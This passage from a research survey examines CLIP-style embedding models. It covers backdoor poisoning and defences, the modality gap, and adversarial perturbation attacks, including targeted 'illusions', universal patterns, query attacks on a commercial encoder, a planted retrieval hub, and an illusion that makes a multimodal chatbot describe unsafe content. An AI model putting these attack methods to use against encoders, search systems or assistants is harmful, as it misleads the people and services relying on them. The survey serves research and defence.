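3. It fills in each region with plausible background and calculates a score, α·Δe + β·ΔSim. Here Δe is the distance that the embedding moves, ΔSim is the average drop in similarity to the captions that had fitted best, and α and β are fixed weights.
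4. It keeps the filled-in version of every region whose score exceeds a threshold.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it on a ViT-B/16 that they had poisoned. These are attack success rates on STL-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. CleanerCLIP is a later method related to CleanCLIP that also fine-tunes on captions with altered details.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | CLIPGuard |
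|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 98.2% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Faint overlay on the whole picture | 97.3% | 31.2% | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| Physical object as trigger | 99.5% | 72.8% | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| BadCLIP | 98.2% | 53.4% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Writing in the picture | 95.3% | 69.2% | 65.1% | 5.0% |

CleanCLIP works well against a simple patch but much less well against BadCLIP, which was designed to withstand it. Neither form of fine-tuning does much against attacks that use writing in pictures, which makes sense because clean captions also teach CLIP to read.

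In its own tests, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four older types of backdoor on STL-10 from 98.41% to 3.22%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. The method probably paints over some of the objects the model should recognise, because the object itself can easily be the most sensitive region of a clean picture.

The second test set is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although it is labeled ImageNet in the results tables. The undefended model averaged only 58% accuracy on the subset's clean pictures, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gets 68% on all 1,000 classes. Either the poisoning badly damaged the model or something is wrong with the test. The paper also reports two clean accuracies, 52.37% and 58.37%, for what appears to be the same experiment.

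The amount of poison is a bigger problem. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put the trigger in 10% of the training images, and in 5 to 20% in a further test, while Carlini and Terzis needed only 0.01%. A model trained on the larger share of poisoned images may react much more strongly to the trigger, and CLIPGuard looks for strong reactions.

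## What the shared space looks like, as measured from 2022

The arrangement of vectors in the shared space determines how far an image's embedding has to move before CLIP changes its answer. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions, even though CLIP's loss pulls each image towards its own caption. The paper named this separation the modality gap.

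### Two cones

Liang and colleagues used 5,000 captioned COCO images to compare last-layer vectors within each encoder. In CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.47 between pairs of image vectors and 0.51 between pairs of text vectors. Pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions would average 0 and rarely fall outside ±0.1. Even the least similar pairs had a slightly positive cosine similarity, so each encoder uses only a narrow cone of the available directions.

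The cone exists before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine was 0.99, and cones also appeared when the input was random noise. The cause seems to be the nonlinear steps between layers, since a stack of linear layers showed little of the effect. When Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times, they got 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so image and text embeddings are apart before training begins.

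After training, the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. For comparison, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. The average squared distance within matched pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the centres, which is 0.67. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the average cosine similarity of matched pairs is at most 1 − 0.67/2, or 0.66.

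### Why the loss tolerates a gap

The loss depends only on how the right caption's score compares with the scores of the other captions in the batch. If all images have the same component a along some direction, and all texts have the same component b, that direction adds ab to the cosine similarity of every image-text pair. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 give exactly the same probabilities as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. In SigLIP's loss, the learned bias can offset the constant.

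Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) worked out how training reaches such an arrangement in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* If the embeddings start as two tight clusters far apart, the gradient first removes each cluster's variation along the line between them. That direction then adds the same amount to every similarity, so nothing pushes the clusters together. Training aligns the pairs in the other directions, and the loss ends near zero with the gap still there. The proof assumes that, after the first stage, the probabilities each caption receives from all the pictures add up to one. This was roughly true late in the team's small simulations.

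Real models fit this description fairly well. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured 23 combinations of CLIP or SigLIP encoder and dataset. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres.

### What a lead of 0.05 is worth

When the correct caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than a wrong caption's, CLIP's logit scale of 100 turns that gap into odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, for the correct caption. An attacker can make the wrong caption rank higher by shifting the gap by just over 0.05, for example by lowering the correct caption's similarity by 0.026 and raising the wrong one's by the same amount. A shift of 0.10 gives odds of 148 to 1 for the wrong caption.

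The angle involved is small. Let x be the picture's embedding and t₁ and t₂ the captions' embeddings, so that the lead is x · (t₁ − t₂). If the captions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, t₁ − t₂ has length 1, and turning x by 2.9 degrees in the best direction removes a lead of 0.05. If the similarity is 0.9, t₁ − t₂ is shorter and the turn has to be 6.4 degrees. With the same lead, it is easier to move a picture to an unrelated caption than to a similar one, although unrelated captions usually start further behind.

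### The dispute over the cause

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap between image and text embeddings to both the starting weights and the loss. They trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO with the temperature fixed at 0.01, CLIP's final value. In the first model, the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04. That gap grew to 0.75 during training, so the loss can create a gap as well as preserve one.

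The gap also depends on temperature. Fine-tuning CLIP at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 greatly shrank or closed it, while low temperatures kept it open. In a simulation with six image-text pairs, a low temperature favoured a gap only if some images lay closer to the wrong text than to their own. These experiments used batches of 64 or fewer, far smaller than CLIP's 32,768.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that the gap between image and text embeddings has little to do with the difference between pictures and text. A gap remained after training even with the other suspected causes removed, so the paper proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) ran a particularly clean version of this test in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two separate encoders identical starting weights and trained them on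 pairs of images, each made by randomly altering one handwritten digit in two ways. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped before training and separated immediately afterwards.

Mager and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which rewards low similarity between mismatched pairs. The encoders can achieve that by moving all their outputs apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform move also lowers the similarity of matched pairs, and softmax ignores a change shared by all pairs. Their remedy, xNCE, still reduced the gap. It swaps some image and text embeddings in each batch, so that some mismatched pairs consist of two images or two texts. After fine-tuning on COCO, xNCE matched the ordinary loss in retrieval and beat it in zero-shot classification on all four datasets they tested.

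Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the data instead. Because captions leave out most of a picture, the image encoder can't determine which details to represent and can't place the picture exactly where its caption will be. Training can then reduce the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar, and they argue that this pushes the two kinds of embedding apart.

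They tested this on images of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, changing only how many attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. When the captions listed every attribute, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to explain if the starting cones are the main cause. CLIP models trained on about 12 million web pairs also had larger gaps when they removed half or three quarters of each caption.

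This is compatible with the gap that Mager and colleagues got from two copies of the same picture, because they had rotated, cropped and added noise to each copy separately. Neither copy therefore fully determined the other. Both results, and the simulation with mismatched pairs, are consistent with a gap that appears when the temperature is low and the model can't match every pair perfectly. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) objects that most explanations so far rest on numerical examples with only a few pairs.

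### Whether closing the gap helps

The first results were mixed. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's embeddings along the line between the image and text centres and recorded the best accuracy for each dataset. Widening the gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 54.1% to 56.5%. These small gains are less reliable than they look because each is the best result from many shifts.

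Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 published models and found that those with larger gaps between image and text embeddings did slightly better. Larger models and datasets probably explain this, since the relationship reversed once the team controlled for such factors. Two dimensions were enough to separate images from texts perfectly, but when the team tried to close the gap after training by setting the most strongly separating dimensions to zero, accuracy fell sharply. It recovered only partly as they removed more dimensions.

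Sharma and Saxena showed that much of the disagreement comes from treating different operations and tasks as the same. They tested four gap-reduction methods on three tasks. The third task is to find the text that matches a picture, or the picture that matches a text, in a collection containing both. It is scored by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are nearer the top of the first ten results.

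| Change to the embeddings | Zero-shot classification | Ordinary image-text retrieval | Mixed collection (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average along the main gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
| Delete that direction | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale vectors to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full image or text average and rescale | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

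Reducing the gap between image and text embeddings helps retrieval from collections that mix the two. With unchanged embeddings, a picture is more similar to almost any other picture than to its own caption, so the score in Sharma and Saxena's main test was 0.0002. In ordinary retrieval, all the candidates are of one kind, so the gap does much less harm, and removing a direction to reduce it also discards some useful information.

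The first row of the table also shows how narrow CLIP's margins are. Subtracting one fixed vector from every picture changed 27% of the predictions. The subtraction helps some classes more than others because class descriptions differ slightly along the gap direction. It changed 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

Chowers and colleagues avoided this side effect by making the shift perpendicular to all the variation among the texts. Moving every text by such a vector can't change which one is nearest to a picture, and accuracy stayed the same in their tests. Robustness, which they defined as the share of answers that stay the same after random noise is added to the text embeddings, rose steadily as the gap closed for every model they tested. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded the embeddings to save storage and when they rephrased the answers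 to questions about pictures.

This kind of robustness is different from resistance to an attacker. For a given picture, the difference between two captions' scores depends on t₁ − t₂, the difference between their embeddings. Closing the gap by moving both captions by the same vector leaves t₁ − t₂ unchanged, so an altered picture has the same effect on the answer whether the gap is open or closed.

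### Captions as bags of words

A model can also match an image to its caption within a batch without using all the information in the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Its benchmark, ARO, has over 50,000 cases. One part swaps the two objects in a relation, and another swaps the attributes of two objects, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The other two parts compare the correct caption with four reorderings of its words.

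| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP did clearly better than guessing on word order but still missed about half of the cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models of this kind have little or no preference for correctly ordered sentences, which is too strong for CLIP.

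The likely reason is that models seldom need to use word order in training. A batch of random web captions rarely contains the same words in two arrangements, so knowing which words go with the picture is usually enough to pick the right caption. Standard retrieval tests have the same weakness. When the team shuffled the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k, most models' scores fell only slightly.

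NegCLIP, in the last column, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO. Each training batch also included a false caption for every picture, made by swapping words or phrases in the true caption, and a set of very similar pictures with their captions. NegCLIP kept most of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that a model can solve tests like ARO without the picture. The wrong caption may be implausible, such as "the grass is eating the horse", and a shuffled caption is usually ungrammatical. They gave the captions alone to two language models, one that judges plausibility and one that judges grammar. On 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks, one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

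Hsieh and colleagues' own benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed any that were actually true. The team then balanced the set so that the true caption was no more likely than the false one to get the higher plausibility or grammar score. Fine-tuning on swapped captions helped much less on SugarCrepe than on the older benchmarks, so NegCLIP's gains in the table are probably inflated. The objection weakens the original finding less, because CLIP did poorly on ARO even though the answer could often be guessed from the text alone, and CLIP models still had trouble on SugarCrepe.

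*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that the bag-of-words behavior appears when CLIP compares a picture with a text, not within either kind of embedding. If so, the information may not be lost in the text encoder.

### Hubs

In spaces with many dimensions, some vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. This tendency is called hubness. If 1,000 captions each retrieve their 15 most similar pictures from a collection of 1,000, a picture appears in 15 lists on average, but a hub may appear in hundreds and other pictures in none. *NeighborRetr* (2025) used this count, with lists of 15, to study hubs in CLIP's text-to-image retrieval. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) had found that a few videos came up extremely often in video searches with every method tested. *Balance Act* (2023)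 reports that hubs occur in image, video and audio retrieval and significantly reduce its accuracy.

The cones help explain why a single vector can be close to so many others. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that in ImageBind, a model that adds audio and other inputs to the shared space, the centre of all the text queries has an average cosine similarity of 0.454 with the individual queries. A picture embedded at that centre would outrank the correct result for every query that is more similar to the centre than to the correct result. The modality gap keeps ordinary pictures away from the centre, but an attacker can make a picture that embeds close to it.

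## Moving an image to a chosen meaning, from 2022

An untargeted attack on CLIP moves a picture's embedding away from the right caption. The first perturbation attacks designed for image-text models were untargeted. A targeted attack moves the embedding towards a text the attacker has chosen.

### Perturbing the picture and the caption together

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) attacked CLIP and two related models, ALBEF and TCL, mainly on the task of matching images with captions. Like CLIP, ALBEF and TCL have an image encoder and a text encoder, but they also have a third network that combines the encoders' outputs. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one token of the caption.

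Perturbing the picture and the caption separately can waste effort. If both embeddings happen to move in the same direction, they stay close together and the match survives. The team's method, Co-Attack, therefore changes the caption first, because words can only be swapped and not adjusted slightly. It then looks for the change to the picture that maximises

D(x′, x) + α·D(x′, t′),

where x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and altered pictures, t′ is the embedding of the altered caption, D measures how different two embeddings are, and α is a weight. The second term is what coordinates the two changes.

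In attacks on CLIP ViT-B/16 with Flickr30k, changing only the caption had a 19.6% success rate against image-to-text retrieval (R@1). Changing only the image had a success rate of 56.2%, changing both separately 64.0%, and Co-Attack 73.8%.

These figures seem to be the number of points by which R@1 fell, which makes the attack look weaker than it was. For text-to-image retrieval on COCO, Co-Attack's figure is 32.3%, and an unattacked CLIP with this encoder scores only about 33%, so R@1 would have fallen almost to zero. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives Co-Attack a success rate of 93.3% on the same model and dataset, probably counting the share of correct answers that became wrong. That difference in measurement would explain most of the discrepancy.

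### Why the first attacks transferred poorly

Lu and colleagues tested whether these attacks work on models other than the one used to compute them. The table shows the attacks' success rates for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30k, including those of SGA, the method Lu and colleagues developed.

| Computed on | Tested on | Picture only | Caption only | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
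| ALBEF | TCL | 3.1% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 45.4% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 9.0% | 29.3% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 2.5% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 5.4% | 30.4% | 32.5% | 38.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.1% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.2% |

Perturbed pictures hardly transferred with such a small budget, even between two versions of CLIP. Most of the effect came from the changed captions, except between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture. A changed caption can fool many models because replacing an important word removes information that any of them would need.

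Flickr30k has five captions for each picture. Lu and colleagues traced about half of the failed transfers to pictures that the attack had moved away from one caption but that still matched another in the new model. SGA therefore uses all of a picture's captions and several resized copies of the picture. It makes the captions less similar to the picture, then changes the picture so that all its copies become less similar to all the changed captions, and then changes the captions again. On the model used to compute the attack, this raised the success rate to 99.1% for CLIP ViT-B/16.

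The altered pictures did much less damage on other tasks. Lu and colleagues computed them to disrupt retrieval by ALBEF, then gave them to BLIP, a model that writes captions. BLIP's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 133.3 to 116.0. ALBEF's accuracy at locating described objects fell from 58.5% to 53.6% on altered pictures.

### Aligning a picture with a chosen text

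Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, moved pictures towards a text of the attacker's choice. For a picture x and a target text y, they looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(y) ),

where f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and no entry of δ may exceed the budget ε. They call the result an adversarial illusion, because a person still sees the original picture while its embedding lies close to the target text.

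The team tested this on ImageBind, whose image encoder started from CLIP's, and on AudioCLIP, which adds sound to a CLIP model by fine-tuning it. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random class name as its target. An attack counted as a success if zero-shot classification then returned the target. The table also shows how similar the photographs were to their true labels and to their targets before the attack.

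| Pictures and text compared | ImageBind, chosen as the label | ImageBind, cosine similarity | AudioCLIP, chosen as the label | AudioCLIP, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered, target label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| ε = 1/255, target label | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| ε = 4/255, target label | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| ε = 16/255, target label | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

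Both models assigned the attacker's label more reliably than they assigned true labels to ordinary photographs. Changing each pixel value by one brightness level was enough for the attack to succeed at least 90% of the time.

The embeddings of the altered pictures also moved much further than changing the classification required. A cosine similarity of 0.09 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees and 0.96 to about 17 degrees, so a typical embedding must have turned by roughly 68 degrees or more. In the earlier calculation for CLIP, a turn of 3 to 6 degrees was enough to change the answer.

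### Why an altered picture can beat a true pair

An altered picture can end up closer to its target than a real photograph of the same thing, because training doesn't require matched pairs to be very close. The contrastive loss stops pulling a matched pair together once the right caption clearly outscores the others in the batch. In ImageBind, this leaves matched pairs at an average similarity of only 0.29.

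The attacker's objective contains no other captions, so its gradient keeps moving the picture toward the target until the picture reaches it or the budget runs out. The attacker's problem is also easier than training, because training has to find one set of weights that works for every picture, while the attacker only has to find a perturbation that makes one picture match one text.

Because the two embeddings are this close, an attacker doesn't need to know how someone will use the picture. A program built on a frozen encoder receives only the embedding. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are about 0.3 apart, compared with 1.2 for an average true pair in ImageBind. If the program scores a label by taking a dot product with another vector of length 1, its scores for the altered picture and the target text can differ by at most about 0.3. A more complicated program could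 still produce different results for the two, so the attack has to be tested on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. An ordinary image classifier assigned 64% of the pictures generated from illusions to the target class, and ranked the target in its top five for 92%. For pictures generated from unaltered photographs, the classifier's first choice matched the photograph's true label only 42% of the time, and its top five included that label 64% of the time. The illusions probably did better because the embedding of a class name reflects little except the class, while a photograph's embedding also reflects the rest of the scene.

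Generation requires an embedding that is close to the target in absolute terms, whereas classification only requires the target to be the nearest label. In another experiment, the team attacked ImageBind using only its outputs and stopped as soon as classification failed. The illusions had an average similarity of 0.26 to their targets, slightly below that of true pairs, and classification returned the target 98% of the time. But when BindDiffusion generated pictures from them, the classifier's top choice was never the target. When the team continued the search until the similarity reached 0.37, the target was the top choice for 38% of the generated pictures.

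### Sounds and thermal images

The same objective works for any input that has an encoder in the shared space. ImageBind was trained on pictures paired with text and pictures paired with sounds, but not on sounds paired with text. The sound of barking ends up near pictures of dogs, which end up near the word "dog", so the sound and the word also end up fairly close. This is called emergent alignment, and it lets an attacker compute the cosine similarity between a sound and a sentence.

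Emergent alignment in ImageBind is weak. Real sounds had an average similarity of 0.11 to their correct labels, and zero-shot classification labeled only 23% of them correctly. With an attack budget of 0.05 on the scale of the encoder's input, the model still assigned the attacker's label to every altered sound, and the average similarity to the target was 0.78.

AudioCLIP, which did train on sounds with text, assigned the target label to 93% of altered sounds at a budget of 0.005 and to 99% at 0.05. These budgets aren't comparable between the two models, because ImageBind receives a sound as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, while AudioCLIP receives the waveform. Zhang and colleagues summarise their zero-shot results for the two models as success rates of over 99%, though several figures in their tables are exactly 99%.

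They also used whole captions as targets for sounds. With a budget of 0.05, ImageBind ranked the attacker's caption first for 99% of the altered sounds, while it ranked the right caption first for only 13% of unaltered sounds.

The thermal test was less demanding because the only labels were "person" and "street", so the attacker only had to switch the answer from one to the other. ImageBind mislabeled 32% of the unaltered thermal images, and all of them when the attack had a budget of 8/255. This shows that the thermal encoder is easy to fool on this two-label test.

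The target can also be a type of input that the attacked program doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an app that describes pictures aloud for people who can't see them. The app takes no text, but an attacker can still alter a picture to match a chosen sentence, because the app's image encoder shares an embedding space with a text encoder.

### Public encoders as substitutes for closed ones

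All of these results except the one that used only ImageBind's outputs required the target model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, with two models from OpenCLIP as substitutes and a budget of 16/255:

| Computed on | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| both together | 100% | 90% |

ImageBind is based on a CLIP model with a vision transformer, and AudioCLIP on one with a ResNet-50. Perturbations computed on either CLIP encoder transferred almost perfectly to the model with the same architecture and almost never to the other. A single perturbation computed on both encoders produced an illusion that worked on both models.

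The 90% result for AudioCLIP comes from a partly trained version, released for compatibility with CLIP. The illusions did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version, so the result mainly shows transfer to models that are still very similar to the public encoder.

Amazon's Titan was a harder test because it is a commercial embedding model whose weights and training are secret. Only 3% of the illusions made on public encoders fooled it directly. A query attack, which needs only Titan's outputs, succeeded for 30% of the pictures. Starting the query attack from those illusions raised the success rate to 42%. The average was about 18,000 queries per picture, which cost a little over a dollar at Amazon's price.

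Most of the attack's success against Titan therefore came from queries. The public encoders gave the search a better starting point, but the size of that benefit is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report testing Titan on 50 examples, so the difference between 30% and 42% would be six pictures. They suspect that Titan is partly based on CLIP, although the low rate of direct transfer offers little support for this.

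### One perturbation for every picture

The attacks described above compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. *AdvCLIP* (2023) produced a universal patch meant to fool models built on CLIP for any later task, and reported success with five versions of CLIP's image encoder on eight datasets. It assumed that the attacker had access to much the same encoder as the victim.

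In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) wanted a pattern that also works on unknown encoders. They minimised the similarity between each picture's embeddings with and without the pattern, averaged over many pictures and several public CLIP encoders. Each step uses only a few encoders from a larger collection, favouring those that the current pattern fools least. They also describe a targeted version, which instead raises the similarity to a chosen text.

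They tested the untargeted patterns on nine CLIP-type encoders that weren't in the collection, with a budget of 12/255. Success is measured as the relative drop in the model's score, so 50% means the model lost half its original accuracy. The table also includes the earlier methods Meta-UAP, designed for ordinary image classifiers, and C-PGC, designed for CLIP.

| Perturbation | Average over eight classification datasets | ImageNet | COCO, image to text |
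|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 3.1% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Meta-UAP, ordinary classifiers | 50.8% | 30.9% | 42.5% |
| C-PGC, one CLIP encoder | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' objective, one CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

AdvCLIP's patch had almost no effect on encoders that weren't used to make it. X-Transfer's results depended most on the number of encoders. How it chooses them matters less than the paper suggests, since choosing at random from the same 16 encoders still averaged 66.9%.

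The encoders' architecture also affects transfer. Patterns computed on vision transformers transferred to ResNets, but those computed on ResNets did poorly against vision transformers. Lu and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction.

The patterns contain recognisable shapes, which is unusual for untargeted perturbations. Many look to people like buildings mixed with nonsense text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. Patterns computed on encoders trained with satellite images look like satellite images. The patterns therefore seem to reflect what the encoders learned from their data, but people cannot tell from the shapes how CLIP will interpret them.

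### From CLIP to models adapted from it

Many systems use CLIP's encoder only after fine-tuning it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, studied whether an attack on CLIP also works on DenseCLIP, a version adapted for detecting objects, and the reverse. They changed only the pictures, with a budget of 8/255, and used ResNet-50 versions of both models. The figures are again relative drops in score:

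| Computed on | CLIP, image-to-text retrieval | DenseCLIP, object detection |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.8% | 15.8% |
| DenseCLIP | 9.0% | 100% |
| both at once | 15.7% | 100% |
| DenseCLIP first, then CLIP | 99.5% | 78.8% |

An attack that completely disabled CLIP did little to DenseCLIP, even though DenseCLIP started from CLIP's weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and a detector also needs local information about each part of the picture, whereas CLIP retrieval uses one vector for the whole picture. A perturbation that ruins that vector can evidently leave much of the local information usable.

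Attacking both models at once didn't solve the problem, because their gradients often pointed in different directions and the detector's gradients dominated. Attacking them one after the other worked much better. The last row gives 78.8%, while another of the paper's tables gives 89.8% for what appears to be the same setting, but both figures are far above 15.8%. For ZegCLIP, which adapts CLIP to label every pixel, the two-stage attack caused drops of 74.9% in segmentation and 91.7% in CLIP's retrieval. In these tests, an image reliably fooled both kinds of model only when the attacker had prepared it for both.

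Other studies disagree about how well attacks transfer between tasks. *VLATTACK* (2023) transferred attacks from public pretrained models to fine-tuned ones, across five models and six tasks, and reported better results than earlier methods. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed universal perturbations for retrieval and tested them on captioning and on locating described objects. Every method it tested became notably less effective, which it attributes to the tasks differing too much in data, architectures and training objectives.

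### What the shared space adds

Small perturbations fooled ordinary classifiers years before CLIP, so an attack's high success rate doesn't by itself show that the shared embedding space is the cause. In their survey, Jain and colleagues list weaknesses that encoders inherit from ordinary image models and treat the shared space as a separate target. This distinction is useful, but the experiments rarely measure the two separately.

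There is little sign that contrastive training makes an image encoder easier to perturb. Zhang and colleagues' Co-Attack study compared ALBEF with CLIP, both with ViT-B/16 image encoders, and found no clear difference in robustness. If the study's figures are drops in points, the comparison is hard to interpret because the models started from different scores. Lu and colleagues attacked only the images and got success rates of 52.5% for ALBEF, 70.9% for CLIP with a vision transformer, 77.9% for TCL and 86.5% for CLIP with a ResNet-101. The two CLIP models were not consistently easier to attack than the other two. However, ALBEF and TCL also compare image and text embeddings directly, so neither can serve as a control without a shared space.

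The closest thing to such a control is Meta-UAP in Huang and colleagues' tests. Its patterns, designed for ordinary classifiers, damaged unfamiliar CLIP encoders about as much on average as the best earlier patterns designed for CLIP. Meta-UAP did better on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but almost 10 points worse on ImageNet. Still, CLIP seems to share a large part of its weakness to universal perturbations with image classifiers in general.

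The shared space clearly adds the ability to name a target in words instead of choosing from a classifier's list of labels. Most of the image results in *Adversarial Illusions* don't demonstrate this, because the targets were ImageNet class names, which an ordinary classifier also has. The results for sounds are better evidence because they used whole captions as targets.

Zhang and colleagues aligned thermal images with the phrase "A criminal with a gun" and passed them to PandaGPT, a chatbot built on ImageBind. GPT-4o classified about two thirds of the chatbot's descriptions as mentioning something unsafe (64% in the paper's text, 68% in its table), compared with none for the original images.

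An attacker without a text encoder could still move a picture's embedding towards that of another picture. The main advantage of a text target is that the attacker doesn't need to find a suitable example picture. Text can also describe targets that would be hard to photograph. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare text targets with picture targets, so their results don't show whether one kind is easier to reach.

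One altered picture generally misleads every task that uses the same embedding from the same frozen encoder, as the classification and generation tests with ImageBind show. The effect can disappear in other programs. When Zhang and colleagues gave their illusions to an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier, it still assigned the original label to 77% of them, compared with 85% before the attack, and never chose the attacker's label. DenseCLIP also resists attacks on CLIP.

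Reusing an encoder would carry this risk even without a shared space, since several programs could also depend on one network trained with ImageNet labels. The shared space exposes more programs because it connects different kinds of input and output. Zhang and colleagues altered sounds so that BindDiffusion generated pictures of the attacker's target, though they give only individual examples of this.

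Perturbations transferred between ordinary networks before CLIP. CLIP makes substitutes more useful because many public encoders exist, and many products probably contain one of them or a closely related one. X-Transfer is the best evidence that a large collection of substitutes helps. But all 64 of its substitutes were CLIP encoders, so the results can't separate the benefit of using many models from the benefit of training them on images and text. Huang and colleagues assume that CLIP's broad abilities make its encoders especially good substitutes. Repeating the attack with 64 ordinary classifiers would test this assumption.

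## From the encoder to the systems built on it, from 2023

The effect of a false embedding depends on the program that receives it. Search engines and quality scores are based directly on comparisons between embeddings, so a false embedding immediately affects their results. In a VLM, the picture's vectors first pass through a language model, and the evidence is mixed on how reliably an attack still works after that step.

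### A planted hub in search results

An image search engine encodes each picture in its collection once and stores the vectors. For each query, it encodes the text and returns the pictures with the highest cosine similarity. Anyone who can upload a picture can therefore add a vector to the collection.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* tested whether an attacker can turn any picture into a hub, an item whose embedding is close to those of very many queries. The attack averages the embeddings of some sample queries and perturbs the picture until its embedding is close to that average.

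This works because text embeddings lie in a narrow cone. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity to their centre is the square root of their average similarity to one another. Captions in ImageBind have an average similarity of 0.219 to one another, which predicts an average similarity to the centre of about 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. Photographs have an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own captions. The altered pictures didn't quite reach the centre, but their average similarity to the queries was 0.392, enough to outrank most correct results.

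The main test used 5,000 COCO photographs, with their 25,000 captions as queries. Each hub was made using 100 of the captions and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In ImageBind, one altered picture came first for over 21,000 of the queries, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102. The correct photograph came first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%. It was still in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%, because a single hub takes up only one place.

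| Search with ImageBind | Items in the collection | Hub ranked first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 5,000 | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Text to sound | 816 | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Image to image (birds) | 200 | 5.5% | 87.7% |

Hubs rarely ranked first when the query was an image. The modality gap probably explains this, since an image query already has close neighbours among the other images.

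A hub can also target one topic. Hubs aimed at clusters of related captions ranked first for all of the targeted captions and for 8.6% of the others. The 100% is less impressive because each hub seems to have been tested on the same captions used to make it. In a better test, hubs made from another dataset's video captions still ranked first for 91.1% of the related COCO captions.

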